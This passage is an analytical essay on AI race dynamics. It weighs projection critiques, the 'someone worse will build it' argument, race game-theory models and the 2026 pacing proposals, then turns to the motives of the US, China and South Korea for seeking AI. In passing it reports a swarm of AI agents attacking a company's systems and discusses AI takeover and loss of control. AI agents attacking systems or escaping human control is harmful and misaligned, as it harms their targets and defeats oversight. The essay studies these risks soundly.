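Some critics think the fear of domination mostly reflects the people who hold it. In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017), the science fiction writer Ted Chiang argues that when technology executives imagine superintelligence, they picture "no-holds-barred capitalism". They expect a superintelligence to pursue its goals no matter whom it harms because their own companies behave that way. Stephen Cave, whose survey of hopes and fears about AI linked dominance with uprising, makes a broader argument in *Intelligence: a history* (2017). For centuries, he says, powerful Western men claimed that their superior intelligence entitled them to rule women, slaves and colonised peoples. Men who believe this have good reason to dread something more intelligent than themselves.

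The usual reply is that a fear's origin does not determine whether it is justified. A burglar who fears burglars because he knows what he would do with an open window should still lock his house, and he may be a better judge of locks than his honest neighbours. Similarly, a man who has pushed partners out of companies might be good at spotting someone who plans to do the same with AGI.

Chiang and Cave do weaken one argument for the fear. If the only reason to believe that superintelligence will try to dominate people is that several billionaires find it obvious, then explaining why billionaires would find it obvious removes that reason. Other arguments, such as those about how training might give an AI goals nobody intended, have to be judged on their own merits.

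Their explanation also works better for machines than for people. Musk and Hassabis were both ambitious founders who wanted to build AGI, so Musk had some basis for guessing how Hassabis might behave once he had it. He had much less basis for guessing how a machine would behave, since nothing guarantees that it would have a founder's ambitions. The evidence suggests that he was largely wrong about Hassabis. But his general worry, that whoever built AGI might end up with unchecked power, was plausible enough that Brockman and Sutskever raised it about Musk himself eighteen months later.

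Projection also can't explain the fears of people who have never dominated anyone. Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers she suspected that a number of people did not want to put humanity's future in Musk's hands. Most of those people will never run a company or a country, and they can object to Altman or Hassabis for the same reason.

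## The argument that someone worse will build it

A builder who fears a rival can use that fear as an argument for building advanced AI himself. Altman gave Musk a short version of this argument in 2015, when the rival was Google. Amodei (2026) applies it to governments in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". The full argument has five premises.

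1. Somebody will build advanced AI whatever we do.
2. Whoever builds it first will gain lasting power over everyone else.
3. Our rival would use that power worse than we would.
4. Joining the race does not add enough danger to outweigh the benefit of stopping the rival from winning.
5. Winning will not change us for the worse.

The conclusion is that we should try to build it first.

### Are the premises true?

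The best reason to think somebody will build advanced AI is that so many people are trying. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries. Rendall and his colleagues also expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which would make a permanent ban very hard to enforce. But a builder in a hurry must also believe that a particular rival will finish soon. Much of the evidence each company has for this is its rivals' own work. If Anthropic and OpenAI each build it because they expect the other to, both are right, but they could both stop if they agreed to.

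The winner could most plausibly gain lasting power if AI can speed up AI research, because a small lead might then grow quickly. The evaluation organisation METR reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. However, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that a slight lead is enough. An actor whose AI is at level 30 might overwhelm a rival at level 15, but not one at level 29. The rival could also steal the leader's model, train its own on the leader's outputs, or attack the leader's data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rate AI companies' security at two or three on a five-level scale, where only the top level keeps out the best-resourced states.

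According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei says that the top American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, or more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A lead this small would bring lasting power only if AI began improving itself extremely fast, which is also when people would be most likely to lose control of it.

Anthropic argues in a paper on AI leadership in 2028 that democracies must lead because they can shape the rules and norms that govern AI. The usual fear about a worse rival is that a government that already watches its people closely would use better AI to watch them much more closely. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that authoritarianism is an "internal characteristic of countries" and does not make a country a threat to others. It also notes that Amodei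 concedes the Chinese people are the most likely victims of AI-enabled repression in China.

A benevolent builder should care about the Chinese people too, so this objection does not settle the matter. But finishing six to twelve months before China would not protect them, because their government would still get the technology. To do that, the winner would have to stop China from building advanced AI or overthrow its government. Anyone who wants to race for the sake of the Chinese people should say which they intend.

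Amodei answers the worry about added danger with what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which a careful company makes its competitors more careful. When someone takes a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice once a few recruits have told them. He admits that this works better for the leading company, and that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

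The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic induces others to race to superintelligence as well as to the top. He thinks this is a bad trade because he finds even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate. He also notes that Amodei concedes a company can set an example from second place. This seems to be a serious problem for Amodei, because the benefit he describes gives Anthropic a reason to be near the front but much less reason to be first.

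Nobody can test in advance whether winning would change the winner. Builders can try to bind themselves beforehand, as Anthropic did by letting a trust elect most of its board. But OpenAI adopted a cap on profits and dropped it before it had won anything. Lasting power will also outlive the people who win it. Companies replace their chief executives and democracies replace their governments, so a builder has to trust successors he will never meet. The longer he expects the winner's power to last, the less confident he should be that it will stay in good hands.

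### How a race makes everyone less careful

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple model to work out how much danger a race adds. Each of *n* teams has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum, *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds AI first. The winner succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

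A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* = 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* = 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The substitution test is in effect a way of asking how large *e* is.

Armstrong and his co-authors look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team reduces its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more than letting a rival win. But the team would have won anyway in one case out of *n*, and in those cases it has only made a disaster more likely, an expected loss of *ε*/*n*. The gain and the loss are equal when *s* = *µ*/(*en*). If *µ* is at least *en*, teams choose total safety.

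If each team knows only its own capability, strong teams can be careful, while weak ones gamble. If everyone knows everyone's capability, only the gap *Δ* between the top two teams matters. To match a leader whose safety is *s*, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to *s* − *Δ*. It will do so only if *s* − *Δ* is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), its expected payoff from letting the leader win. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of *Δ*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, without being overtaken.

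With *µ* = 2, their formulas give the following probabilities of disaster.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity usually make a disaster more likely. More surprisingly, so does more knowledge of capabilities, because a team that knows it is behind, or that a rival is close, has a reason to gamble. But when teams know only their own capability and *µ* is large, adding teams can reduce the risk. With *µ* = 4 and *e* = 0.5, it falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five, because only weak teams gamble and five teams are less likely to all be weak. When *µ* and *e* are both low, it is safer for teams to know everyone's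 capability than to know only their own.

Letting outsiders inspect AI companies can be consistent with the result about knowledge, because the dangerous knowledge in this model is about capability. An inspector could report on a company's precautions without revealing how close it is to finishing. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can make it harder for teams to trust each other and reach agreements.

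The percentages come from a model of a race with one winner and one chance to get things right, so they are not forecasts. The model also leaves out teams with *e* above 1, which would prefer a disaster to a rival's success. Such people may exist. Rendall and his co-authors quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might revive the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", the reverse of the slogan Brockman recommended to Musk.

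### When joining is worth it

In an invented example with two builders, our own safe win is worth 1, the rival's safe win is worth 1 − *e*, and a disaster is worth 0. If we stay out, the rival wins and can take its time, so its system has a 90% chance of being safe and the expected value is 0.9(1 − *e*). If we both race, each of us wins half the time and the winner's system has only a 70% chance of being safe, so the expected value is 0.7(1 − 0.5*e*). Racing is better when *e* is above about 0.36.

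But suppose both sides agree to keep safety at 0.9 and remain equally likely to win. Each then gets 0.9(1 − 0.5*e*), which is better than the race at every level of enmity.

| Enmity (*e*) | We stay out | Both race | Both keep to the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

Even someone who thinks the rival's victory would be as bad as extinction should therefore prefer the agreement to the race, since fear of a rival is a reason to race only if an agreement is impossible.

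The figure of 0.36 depends heavily on how much racing reduces safety. If racing reduced safety only to 0.85, joining would be worthwhile when *e* was above about 0.11, and if it reduced safety to 0.5, *e* would have to be above about 0.62. The figure also assumes that the rival would take its time if we stayed out. If the rival is already racing someone else and would win with 0.7 safety regardless, staying out gives us only 0.7(1 − *e*), and joining is better for anyone who cares at all who wins. This is the strongest form of the argument for founding a careful company when several others are already competing, although it ignores the further haste that a new competitor causes.

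The agreement is also fragile. Suppose one side secretly reduces its safety to 0.8, and so wins 80% of the time, while the other keeps its promise. The cheating side gets 0.64 + 0.18(1 − *e*), which is more than it would get under the agreement when *e* is above about 0.30. Builders who distrust each other this much would need a way to check that the other side is keeping its word.

### The case against racing

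Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing to AGI is not in any country's interest, even that of a country likely to win. They start with a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does, and revise the payoffs in three steps. The numbers are meant only to rank the outcomes.

| Payoff to one side | Both refrain | It races alone | Both race | It alone refrains |
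|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting that the winner will dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The dangers include takeover by AI with the wrong goals, misuse of obedient AI, preventive war, a gradual loss of human influence and a series of disruptions that ends in collapse. Technical work on making AI do what people intend directly addresses only the first. Racing also makes that work harder. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. And finding out that a model is dangerous does little good if competition keeps the company from stopping.

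By the final step, the game has become a stag hunt, in which each side does best to refrain if it expects the other to refrain. The name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts.

A defender of racing should concentrate on that last step. Without it, racing is as good as refraining if the rival refrains, and better if the rival races, so a cautious government would still race. The case for restraint therefore depends on raising the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, which assumes that cooperation can work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that Cold War rivals cooperated, and that the large computing clusters needed for frontier AI are fairly easy to monitor for now. They also argue that a country that refrains makes its rival less likely to race. These arguments are reasonable, but much less certain than their table suggests.

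They also decline to say whether a country should race if it were certain that its opponent would race regardless. Many people who favour racing think they are in almost exactly that position. But the table also leaves out a consideration that helps the critics. If extinction would be much worse than living under a rival, losing the race could be better than a close contest that nobody survives.

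As another alternative, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that states deter each other by threatening to sabotage any project to build superintelligence, with military strikes as a last resort. This would remove the reward for racing, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are unsure whether to recommend it. A state that wrongly believed its rival was training a superintelligence might bomb a data centre and start a nuclear war.

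The same two philosophers wrote the October 2026 paper with Matthew Rendall, so the papers should not count as independent support for each other. Rendall and colleagues say that a country that races risks being overtaken, provoking a war and losing control of its own AI. A war could start through miscalculation, because nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, and both sides might expect to win. One side might also attack out of fear, before the other gained a decisive advantage. They admit that a deliberate attack is doubtful, since the United States and China both have nuclear weapons and policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction.

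They also argue that China does not yet appear to be racing towards superintelligence, at least in its public words and behaviour, and that Americans might provoke the race they fear. A defender can reply that a government planning a secret race would behave the same way in public. That is true, but then China's public behaviour would support neither side, and giving China a reason to race is a strange way to deal with uncertainty about whether it wants to.

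The best reply comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who argued in 2024 that the United States should compete fiercely partly for the sake of safety. A healthy lead would let it "cash in" some of its advantage and spend the time on alignment. The race model partly supports him, because a leader whose lead is public can adopt a safety level of *Δ*/*e*, which rises with the size of the lead.

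Rendall and his co-authors answer that the plan needs several things to go right. China must not attack before the Americans finish. The United States must then be able to intimidate or disarm China without unacceptable losses, and its government must be willing to use its lead to work on safety. This willingness seems the most important condition, because a leader who always thinks the lead is too small will never slow down. An American monopoly could also help a dictator at home.

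They suggest a more modest form of cooperation that doesn't require trust. No country benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share what it learns about alignment. The United States similarly told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons during the Cold War. A defender of racing can accept this proposal too, as long as the shared research doesn't make the rival's AI more capable.

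### Spending the lead

The 2026 proposals to slow down partly test whether builders who fear a rival will use their lead to work on safety. An open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July, and Amodei (2026) took up the phrase in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In 2023 he had thought slowing down made little sense, because studying the models of the time to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up AI research, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He now thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

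His plan has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same sort of access that employees have. Then companies in democracies, with help from their governments, would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

Fear of a rival limits how far this plan goes. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would gain time without sacrificing "the United States' lead in AI". The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips and stop Chinese developers from stealing or copying American models.

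His American competitors replied quickly. Altman agreed and promised to admit evaluators to OpenAI, while Musk wrote "Dario is right". According to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, neither reply fully endorsed the plan. Altman made the only specific promise, and it covered the step that does not by itself require anyone to slow down.

Governments were less welcoming. The blogger Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, and that China's state-run Global Times called the proposal an attempt "to curb China's AI development". The newspaper was partly right, because Amodei wants restraint that keeps China behind. In the invented example, by contrast, the agreement beats the race partly because it leaves the odds even. Suppose China had a one in ten chance of winning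 under Amodei's terms and, generously, an even chance in a race. It would then do better to race whenever its *e* was above about 0.43, even if it sincerely wanted AI to be safe.

Anthropic took some steps on its own. METR agreed in October to assess its models and safety practices. The company paused the general release of new frontier models, in addition to delaying its next model by six weeks and waiting 14 days before using new models for research. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic says the delay let it move staff to security work, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 issues.

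It is hard to tell how much Anthropic gave up by delaying the training of its next model. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date, and that the company kept selling new products, including two models on 9 November. Its author still believes the schedule changed, because Anthropic disclosed the delay in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Amodei has also claimed a larger sacrifice. He says Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up a good part of a several-month lead.

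Google, meanwhile, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. These releases show that Anthropic was holding models back while a competitor was not, though they don't show that Google refused to slow its research.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, thinks all this is far too little. He had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's September plan to slowing to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) says that after reading about the 14-day wait, he should have written 85 instead of 50, and he thinks the driver has to stop.

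Some arithmetic may explain why Amodei doesn't. Häggström supposes that, once AI starts improving itself, six more generations of Anthropic's models would take it to the level that worries him. Six waits of 14 days come to 84 days, well within the American lead over China. Six waits of 60 to 90 days, the period Amodei wants Congress to impose on every American laboratory, come to 12 to 18 months, longer than the six to 12 months he thinks the lead usually is. The true delay would be shorter, because people and older models could keep working during each wait. But a law binding all the American companies deals only with their fear of one another. If they waited much longer than their lead over China, they would have to persuade China to wait too, or accept that it might finish first.

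## Why states seek powerful AI

Whether China would agree to wait depends on why its government wants powerful AI. But a state doesn't have motives the way Musk or Altman does. When people say the United States wants something, they are describing the outcome of an argument among a president, his departments, Congress and the companies that lobby them, who want different things.

American officials' statements and decisions about AI chips in November 2026 can be used to argue either that America fears China or that it doesn't. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was frustrated that the Commerce Department was taking so long to restrict exports of certain Nvidia chips to China. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. President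 Trump, who was about to meet President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, had put off tougher limits, and told reporters the same day that it was no time to insult China. He also told Fox News that the United States might sell China Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the best.

### Three explanations of the bomb

The political scientist Scott Sagan (1996) dealt with the same problem in *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* by comparing three explanations. The usual one was that governments build the bomb for security, when they face a serious military threat they can't meet another way. Sagan complained that scholars often started from a decision to build and worked backwards until they found a threat that "must" have caused it. He said they also trusted leaders' accounts, although leaders like to say they acted in the national interest.

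India is his best example of domestic interests leading a state to build nuclear weapons. China tested a bomb in 1964, two years after the two countries fought a war, but India started no crash programme and tested a device only in 1974. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi made the decision with a few advisers and nuclear scientists. The defence minister reportedly heard about the test ten days beforehand, and nobody asked the armed forces how nuclear weapons would affect their plans. Gandhi's government was struggling with a recession, riots and a rail strike, and public support for her rose by a third in the month after the test.

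Sagan argues that France built the bomb for prestige. The French government started secret weapons research in December 1954, before the 1956 Suez crisis that, in the standard account, taught France not to rely on American protection. West Germany, Italy and Sweden had similar reasons to fear the Soviet Union and could also have built a bomb, but did not. When a strategist sent President de Gaulle a book on nuclear doctrine, he replied that the only important question was "Will France remain France?"

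| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Governments build after a rival becomes a threat, and stop when the threat fades or an ally protects them | The programme starts before the threat, or equally threatened governments don't build |
| Domestic interests | The programme grows and shrinks with the influence of the laboratories, officers and politicians who gain from it | Agencies with opposing interests quickly agree once a rival arms, or the policy survives when its opponents take office |
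| Prestige and norms | Governments build what respected states have, and give it up when owning it becomes disreputable | The government hides the weapon, or keeps it at the cost of its standing |

Sagan thinks each explanation fits some cases well and others badly. He may underrate security. *Examining contending explanatory models of nuclear proliferation*, which compares several cases, argues that security concerns influence domestic politics and norms. Israel has never admitted to having nuclear weapons, so it is unlikely to have built them for prestige. Later events also support the security explanation. India tested nuclear weapons again in May 1998, and Pakistan responded with its own tests within weeks. Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on its soil in the 1990s, which Sagan credits largely to the norm against new nuclear states. Russia has since invaded Ukraine twice. The invasions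 have made nuclear restraint look less safe to other states, though they don't show why Ukraine's leaders chose it in 1994.

Economic growth is a fourth reason for states to seek powerful AI, and it doesn't apply to bombs, which earn nothing. A government with no enemies and no one to impress might still want AI to make its people richer.

### The United States

The clearest official call for a race came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum recount, in its 2024 report the commission asked Congress for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. It justified this on security grounds but offered little evidence that China's government was running such a race. The commission also proposed multiyear contracts and funding for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner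 who promoted the idea in the press, was also an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells software to the military. He may have been sincere, but his case fits Sagan's second explanation, that people who already want a programme use foreign threats to justify it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give a smaller example: OpenAI argued against certain rules on copyrighted material by saying that they would hurt America's chances against China.

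One test of the security explanation is whether the US government acts as if it believes the case for racing. If it expected the first AGI to give its owner lasting power over everyone else, it would presumably take charge of the work and guard it as closely as it guarded the atomic bomb. The nearest thing to a new Manhattan Project so far seems to be the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025 and compared to the wartime project. It is meant to speed up scientific research with AI, using the Energy Department's data and computers. Private companies still build the most capable models and sell access to them around the world.

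The government's *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 describes a different race. Its full title begins "Winning the Race", but it defines winning as having the largest AI ecosystem, which would let the United States set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. It calls for American companies to export chips, models and software to allies so that those countries don't buy from China. Nobody would have proposed to win the nuclear arms race by selling the bomb to more countries. Economic growth and business interests explain the plan at least as well as fear does.

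The White House Accord on Super Intelligence fits business interests too. According to the Associated Press, Trump and the heads of leading technology companies signed it on 29 September 2026, and it provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is Trump's name for all AI.) The accord is voluntary, so the companies got rules they could accept. Trump had said that month that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). At the Shenzhen summit in November, he opposed any rules that would "control or stifle" the technology but added that "we have to watch it", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

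The chip restrictions are the best evidence that security motivates American policy, because they cost American companies sales. If business interests alone decided policy, Nvidia would be selling its best chips to China. The government has compromised, though, by licensing sales of the H200, a second-tier Nvidia chip. So security seems to matter a good deal, but the government isn't acting as though it expects the first AGI to settle who rules the world.

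### What the Moon programme was for

The *AI Action Plan* compares the AI race to the space race, which is awkward if the reason for racing is security. Eight days after the Soviet Union put the first man into orbit in April 1961, President Kennedy asked his vice-president whether there was a space programme that promised "dramatic results in which we could win". In May the head of NASA and the defence secretary advised him that such feats brought national prestige even when their scientific, commercial or military value was marginal. Kennedy wanted to beat the Russians to the Moon, but in a taped White House conversation in November 1962 he told the head of NASA that he was "not that interested in space".

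The same advisers also called civilian space projects part of the battle of the Cold War. They thought that newly independent countries were deciding which system to follow and might choose the one that looked stronger. On this view, prestige was a means to security, so asking Kennedy which of the two he wanted would not have produced a useful answer.

During the Apollo programme, the CIA and the Air Force also ran a spy satellite programme called Corona. It photographed Soviet missile sites from 1960 to 1972, and the government kept it secret until 1995. Corona's value depended on the pictures, so it was just as useful in secret, whereas a secret Moon landing would have been nearly worthless. The government kept replacing its spy satellites with better ones because the Soviet Union kept building missiles, but it cancelled the last three planned Moon landings in 1970, soon after the first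 had succeeded.

We can also separate the two motives by imagining that an ally had succeeded first. If Britain had built the best spy satellites and shared the photographs, Americans would have been nearly as safe, but a British Moon landing would have given Kennedy much less of the prestige he wanted.

A government that wants prestige from AI is likely to spend on visible achievements, such as a model with a national name, a high public ranking or the first announcement of AGI. It will probably lose interest once it succeeds, and take little comfort from an ally's success. A government that wants security is likely to spend on protecting models from theft, defending networks and securing its chip supply, much of it in secret, and to continue even if a rival finishes first. If domestic interests drive the spending, the money will probably go to influential companies and regions, and keep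 going there despite repeated failure. If the aim is growth, it will probably go towards getting factories, hospitals and offices to use AI, whoever made it.

These patterns are hard to apply to the United States, where companies do most of the spending and have their own reasons for it. Secrecy also distorts the evidence, because outsiders see nearly all the prestige spending but only some of the security spending.

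### China

In the *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* of July 2017, China's cabinet, the State Council, set the goal of reaching a world-leading level in AI and becoming the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. By then, the core AI industry was to be worth more than 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion at 2017 exchange rates) and related industries more than 10 trillion. The plan can be used to support all of Sagan's explanations, and economic growth as a further motive. It calls AI a new focus of international competition and a new engine of economic development. It also says AI can help the authorities detect changes in the public's mood and will play an irreplaceable role in maintaining social stability, a domestic interest of the ruling party.

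Chinese officials often justify technological ambition with the saying that the backward get beaten. The saying refers mainly to the century after 1839, when Britain, Japan and other powers repeatedly defeated China. Xi Jinping told the country's two scientific academies in June 2014 that backward science and technology was one cause of those defeats. Stalin said much the same in 1931, when he told Soviet managers that they had ten years to catch up with the advanced countries or be crushed.

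The saying expresses both fear and wounded pride. A country that only feared another beating would want enough strength to resist one, while a country that wanted its old standing back would want to be first. The 2017 goal of leading the world looks like more than self-defence requires. But if powerful AI could give one country control over the rest, falling behind the leader might be unsafe, and both motives would then lead to the same policy.

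Domestic interests are easier to spot. At a conference on urban policy in July 2025, Xi complained that officials kept proposing projects in the same few fields, such as AI, computing power and electric vehicles, and asked whether every province needed to develop them. Fear of the United States probably didn't motivate all of these officials. They had learned what Beijing rewarded, or copied their neighbours, as Sagan says poor countries copy rich ones by founding national airlines.

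Scholars disagree about whether China's leaders want AGI. In April 2023 the Politburo, the party's top policymaking body, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI". Later documents are mostly about putting AI to use. Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 that China's AI should be self-reliant and oriented towards applications. In August 2025 the State Council's "AI Plus" policy set targets for adoption rather than capability: more than 70% for new AI devices and agents by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025), like Rendall and his co-authors, finds little evidence that the Chinese government is racing towards superintelligence.

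Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025) take the opposite view in *Wuhan's AI Development*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They describe a plan to use AI throughout Wuhan's factories, commerce and government, and argue that systems that learn from the real world in this way could be China's own route to AGI. If they are right, the adoption targets don't show a lack of interest in AGI. Some Chinese companies do want AGI, though their government may not share that goal. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point and that the ultimate goal was superintelligence.

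China's chip purchases may be better evidence of its priorities than what its officials write. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent reports "a paucity of orders" for the H200, the best chip that China can legally buy, and says this is because China wants to develop its own. He thinks that China's own chips are probably many years behind. A government desperate to reach AGI within a year or two should buy every H200 it can get, while one that cares more about never depending on America again might accept worse chips for years. Chinese companies may have been getting better chips by smuggling them or renting them abroad, and Bessent has an interest in saying that the restrictions work. Still, the low orders suggest that independence matters more to Beijing than speed, which fits the lesson about beatings.

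### Countries behind the leaders

Most governments cannot realistically hope to build the best AI, and they worry about depending on those who can. Many now want "sovereign AI", meaning models, data centres and staff of their own that no foreign company or government can cut off. Jensen Huang recommended it to them for years while running Nvidia, which sells the chips they would need.

States' fear of domination is reasonable. The American rule of 16 November requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies with headquarters in the United States. A Brazilian company therefore needs the US government's permission to get these chips for a data centre in Brazil, while an American competitor does not. Even if the US government grants every request, its power to refuse is a form of domination.

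South Korea has one of the most ambitious programmes. President Lee Jae-myung, who took office in June 2025, wants the country to become one of the world's top three AI powers. His budget for 2026 included about 10.1 trillion won (roughly $7 billion) for AI, around three times as much as the year before. In August 2025 the science ministry chose five teams to build a Korean foundation model, a large general model that other products depend on. It set aside about 530 billion won (nearly $400 million) for the project and asked the teams to reach at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. The ministry planned to drop teams until only the best were left.

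In the first round, in January 2026, the ministry dropped Naver, South Korea's largest internet company, ruling that its model was not independent enough. The model used a component from Qwen, a Chinese model made by Alibaba that anyone can download. A government interested only in growth would have had little reason to reject a free component that worked. Prestige could explain the rule, since a national model with Chinese parts is embarrassing. Security explains it only partly. A foreign component might contain hidden faults, but Alibaba can't withdraw one that Naver has already downloaded.

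The hardware is a more serious weakness. In October 2025 Nvidia agreed to supply South Korea with more than 260,000 of its chips, so a model that Koreans built from scratch would still run on American technology. Building one would still make the country less dependent, because a foreign company can quickly cut off access to its model, while chips that have already arrived keep working for years. The Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix also make most of the memory that Nvidia's best chips need, so a cut-off would hurt both countries.

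The 95% target makes sense as insurance against being cut off, because a slightly worse model at home is much better than none. Ranking third instead of fifth doesn't make a country any safer from that, so the programme's ambition to be in the top three looks like a bid for prestige or a slogan for voters.

### The security dilemma

Sagan's explanations treat each government separately, but governments also frighten one another. In 1950 the political scientist John Herz called this problem the security dilemma. One state arms only to defend itself, another can't be sure of that and arms as well, and the first takes this as proof that it was right to worry. Both end up less safe, even though neither wanted to attack. Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that the problem is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when nobody can tell defensive weapons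 from offensive ones. The second condition applies to AI. A model that finds faults in software can help its owner repair them or break into someone else's computers, and a data centre looks the same from outside in either case.

Bessent's position illustrates the dilemma. He says American laboratories need to keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people are using in cyberattacks. He may well mean it, but Chinese officials who believe him learn that the United States intends to stay ahead permanently and to limit China's access to chips to do so.

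In theory, a dilemma of this kind requires both sides to be mistaken about each other. Beijing is right that Washington wants to keep it behind, because American officials say so openly. It has much less evidence that Washington would use the lead to dominate China. Washington is right that China wants to catch up and that its government would use better AI to watch its own people, since the 2017 plan more or less says so. There is weaker evidence that Beijing is rushing to build AGI and would use it to rule other countries. Each government therefore understands fairly well what the other is doing, but understands its reasons much less well. But intentions can change faster than data centres can be built, so even a government that judged its rival correctly today might want to prepare.

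If fear is the main problem, the US and China should be able to agree on measures that make both safer without weakening either's position. They have tried since Trump and Xi agreed to start talks on AI in Beijing in May 2026. In September they announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the dialogue an "SI Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council calls it an "AI Dialogue". Trump claimed that Xi liked the new name. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording.

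On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved. This would go further than Xi's 2024 agreement with President Biden, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. But VOA notes that no written statement from the talks includes the new agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes China's state news agency, which reported that Xi wanted to "ensure that AI remains under human control". The quoted passage does not mention the military.

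Nobody has explained what the military agreement requires either. The Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, published by Centrum.cz, asks whether a commander would have to approve every strike or only the operation as a whole. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI to decide faster than its enemies. A person given three seconds to approve a machine's recommendation would be involved in the decision but would have little time to check it.

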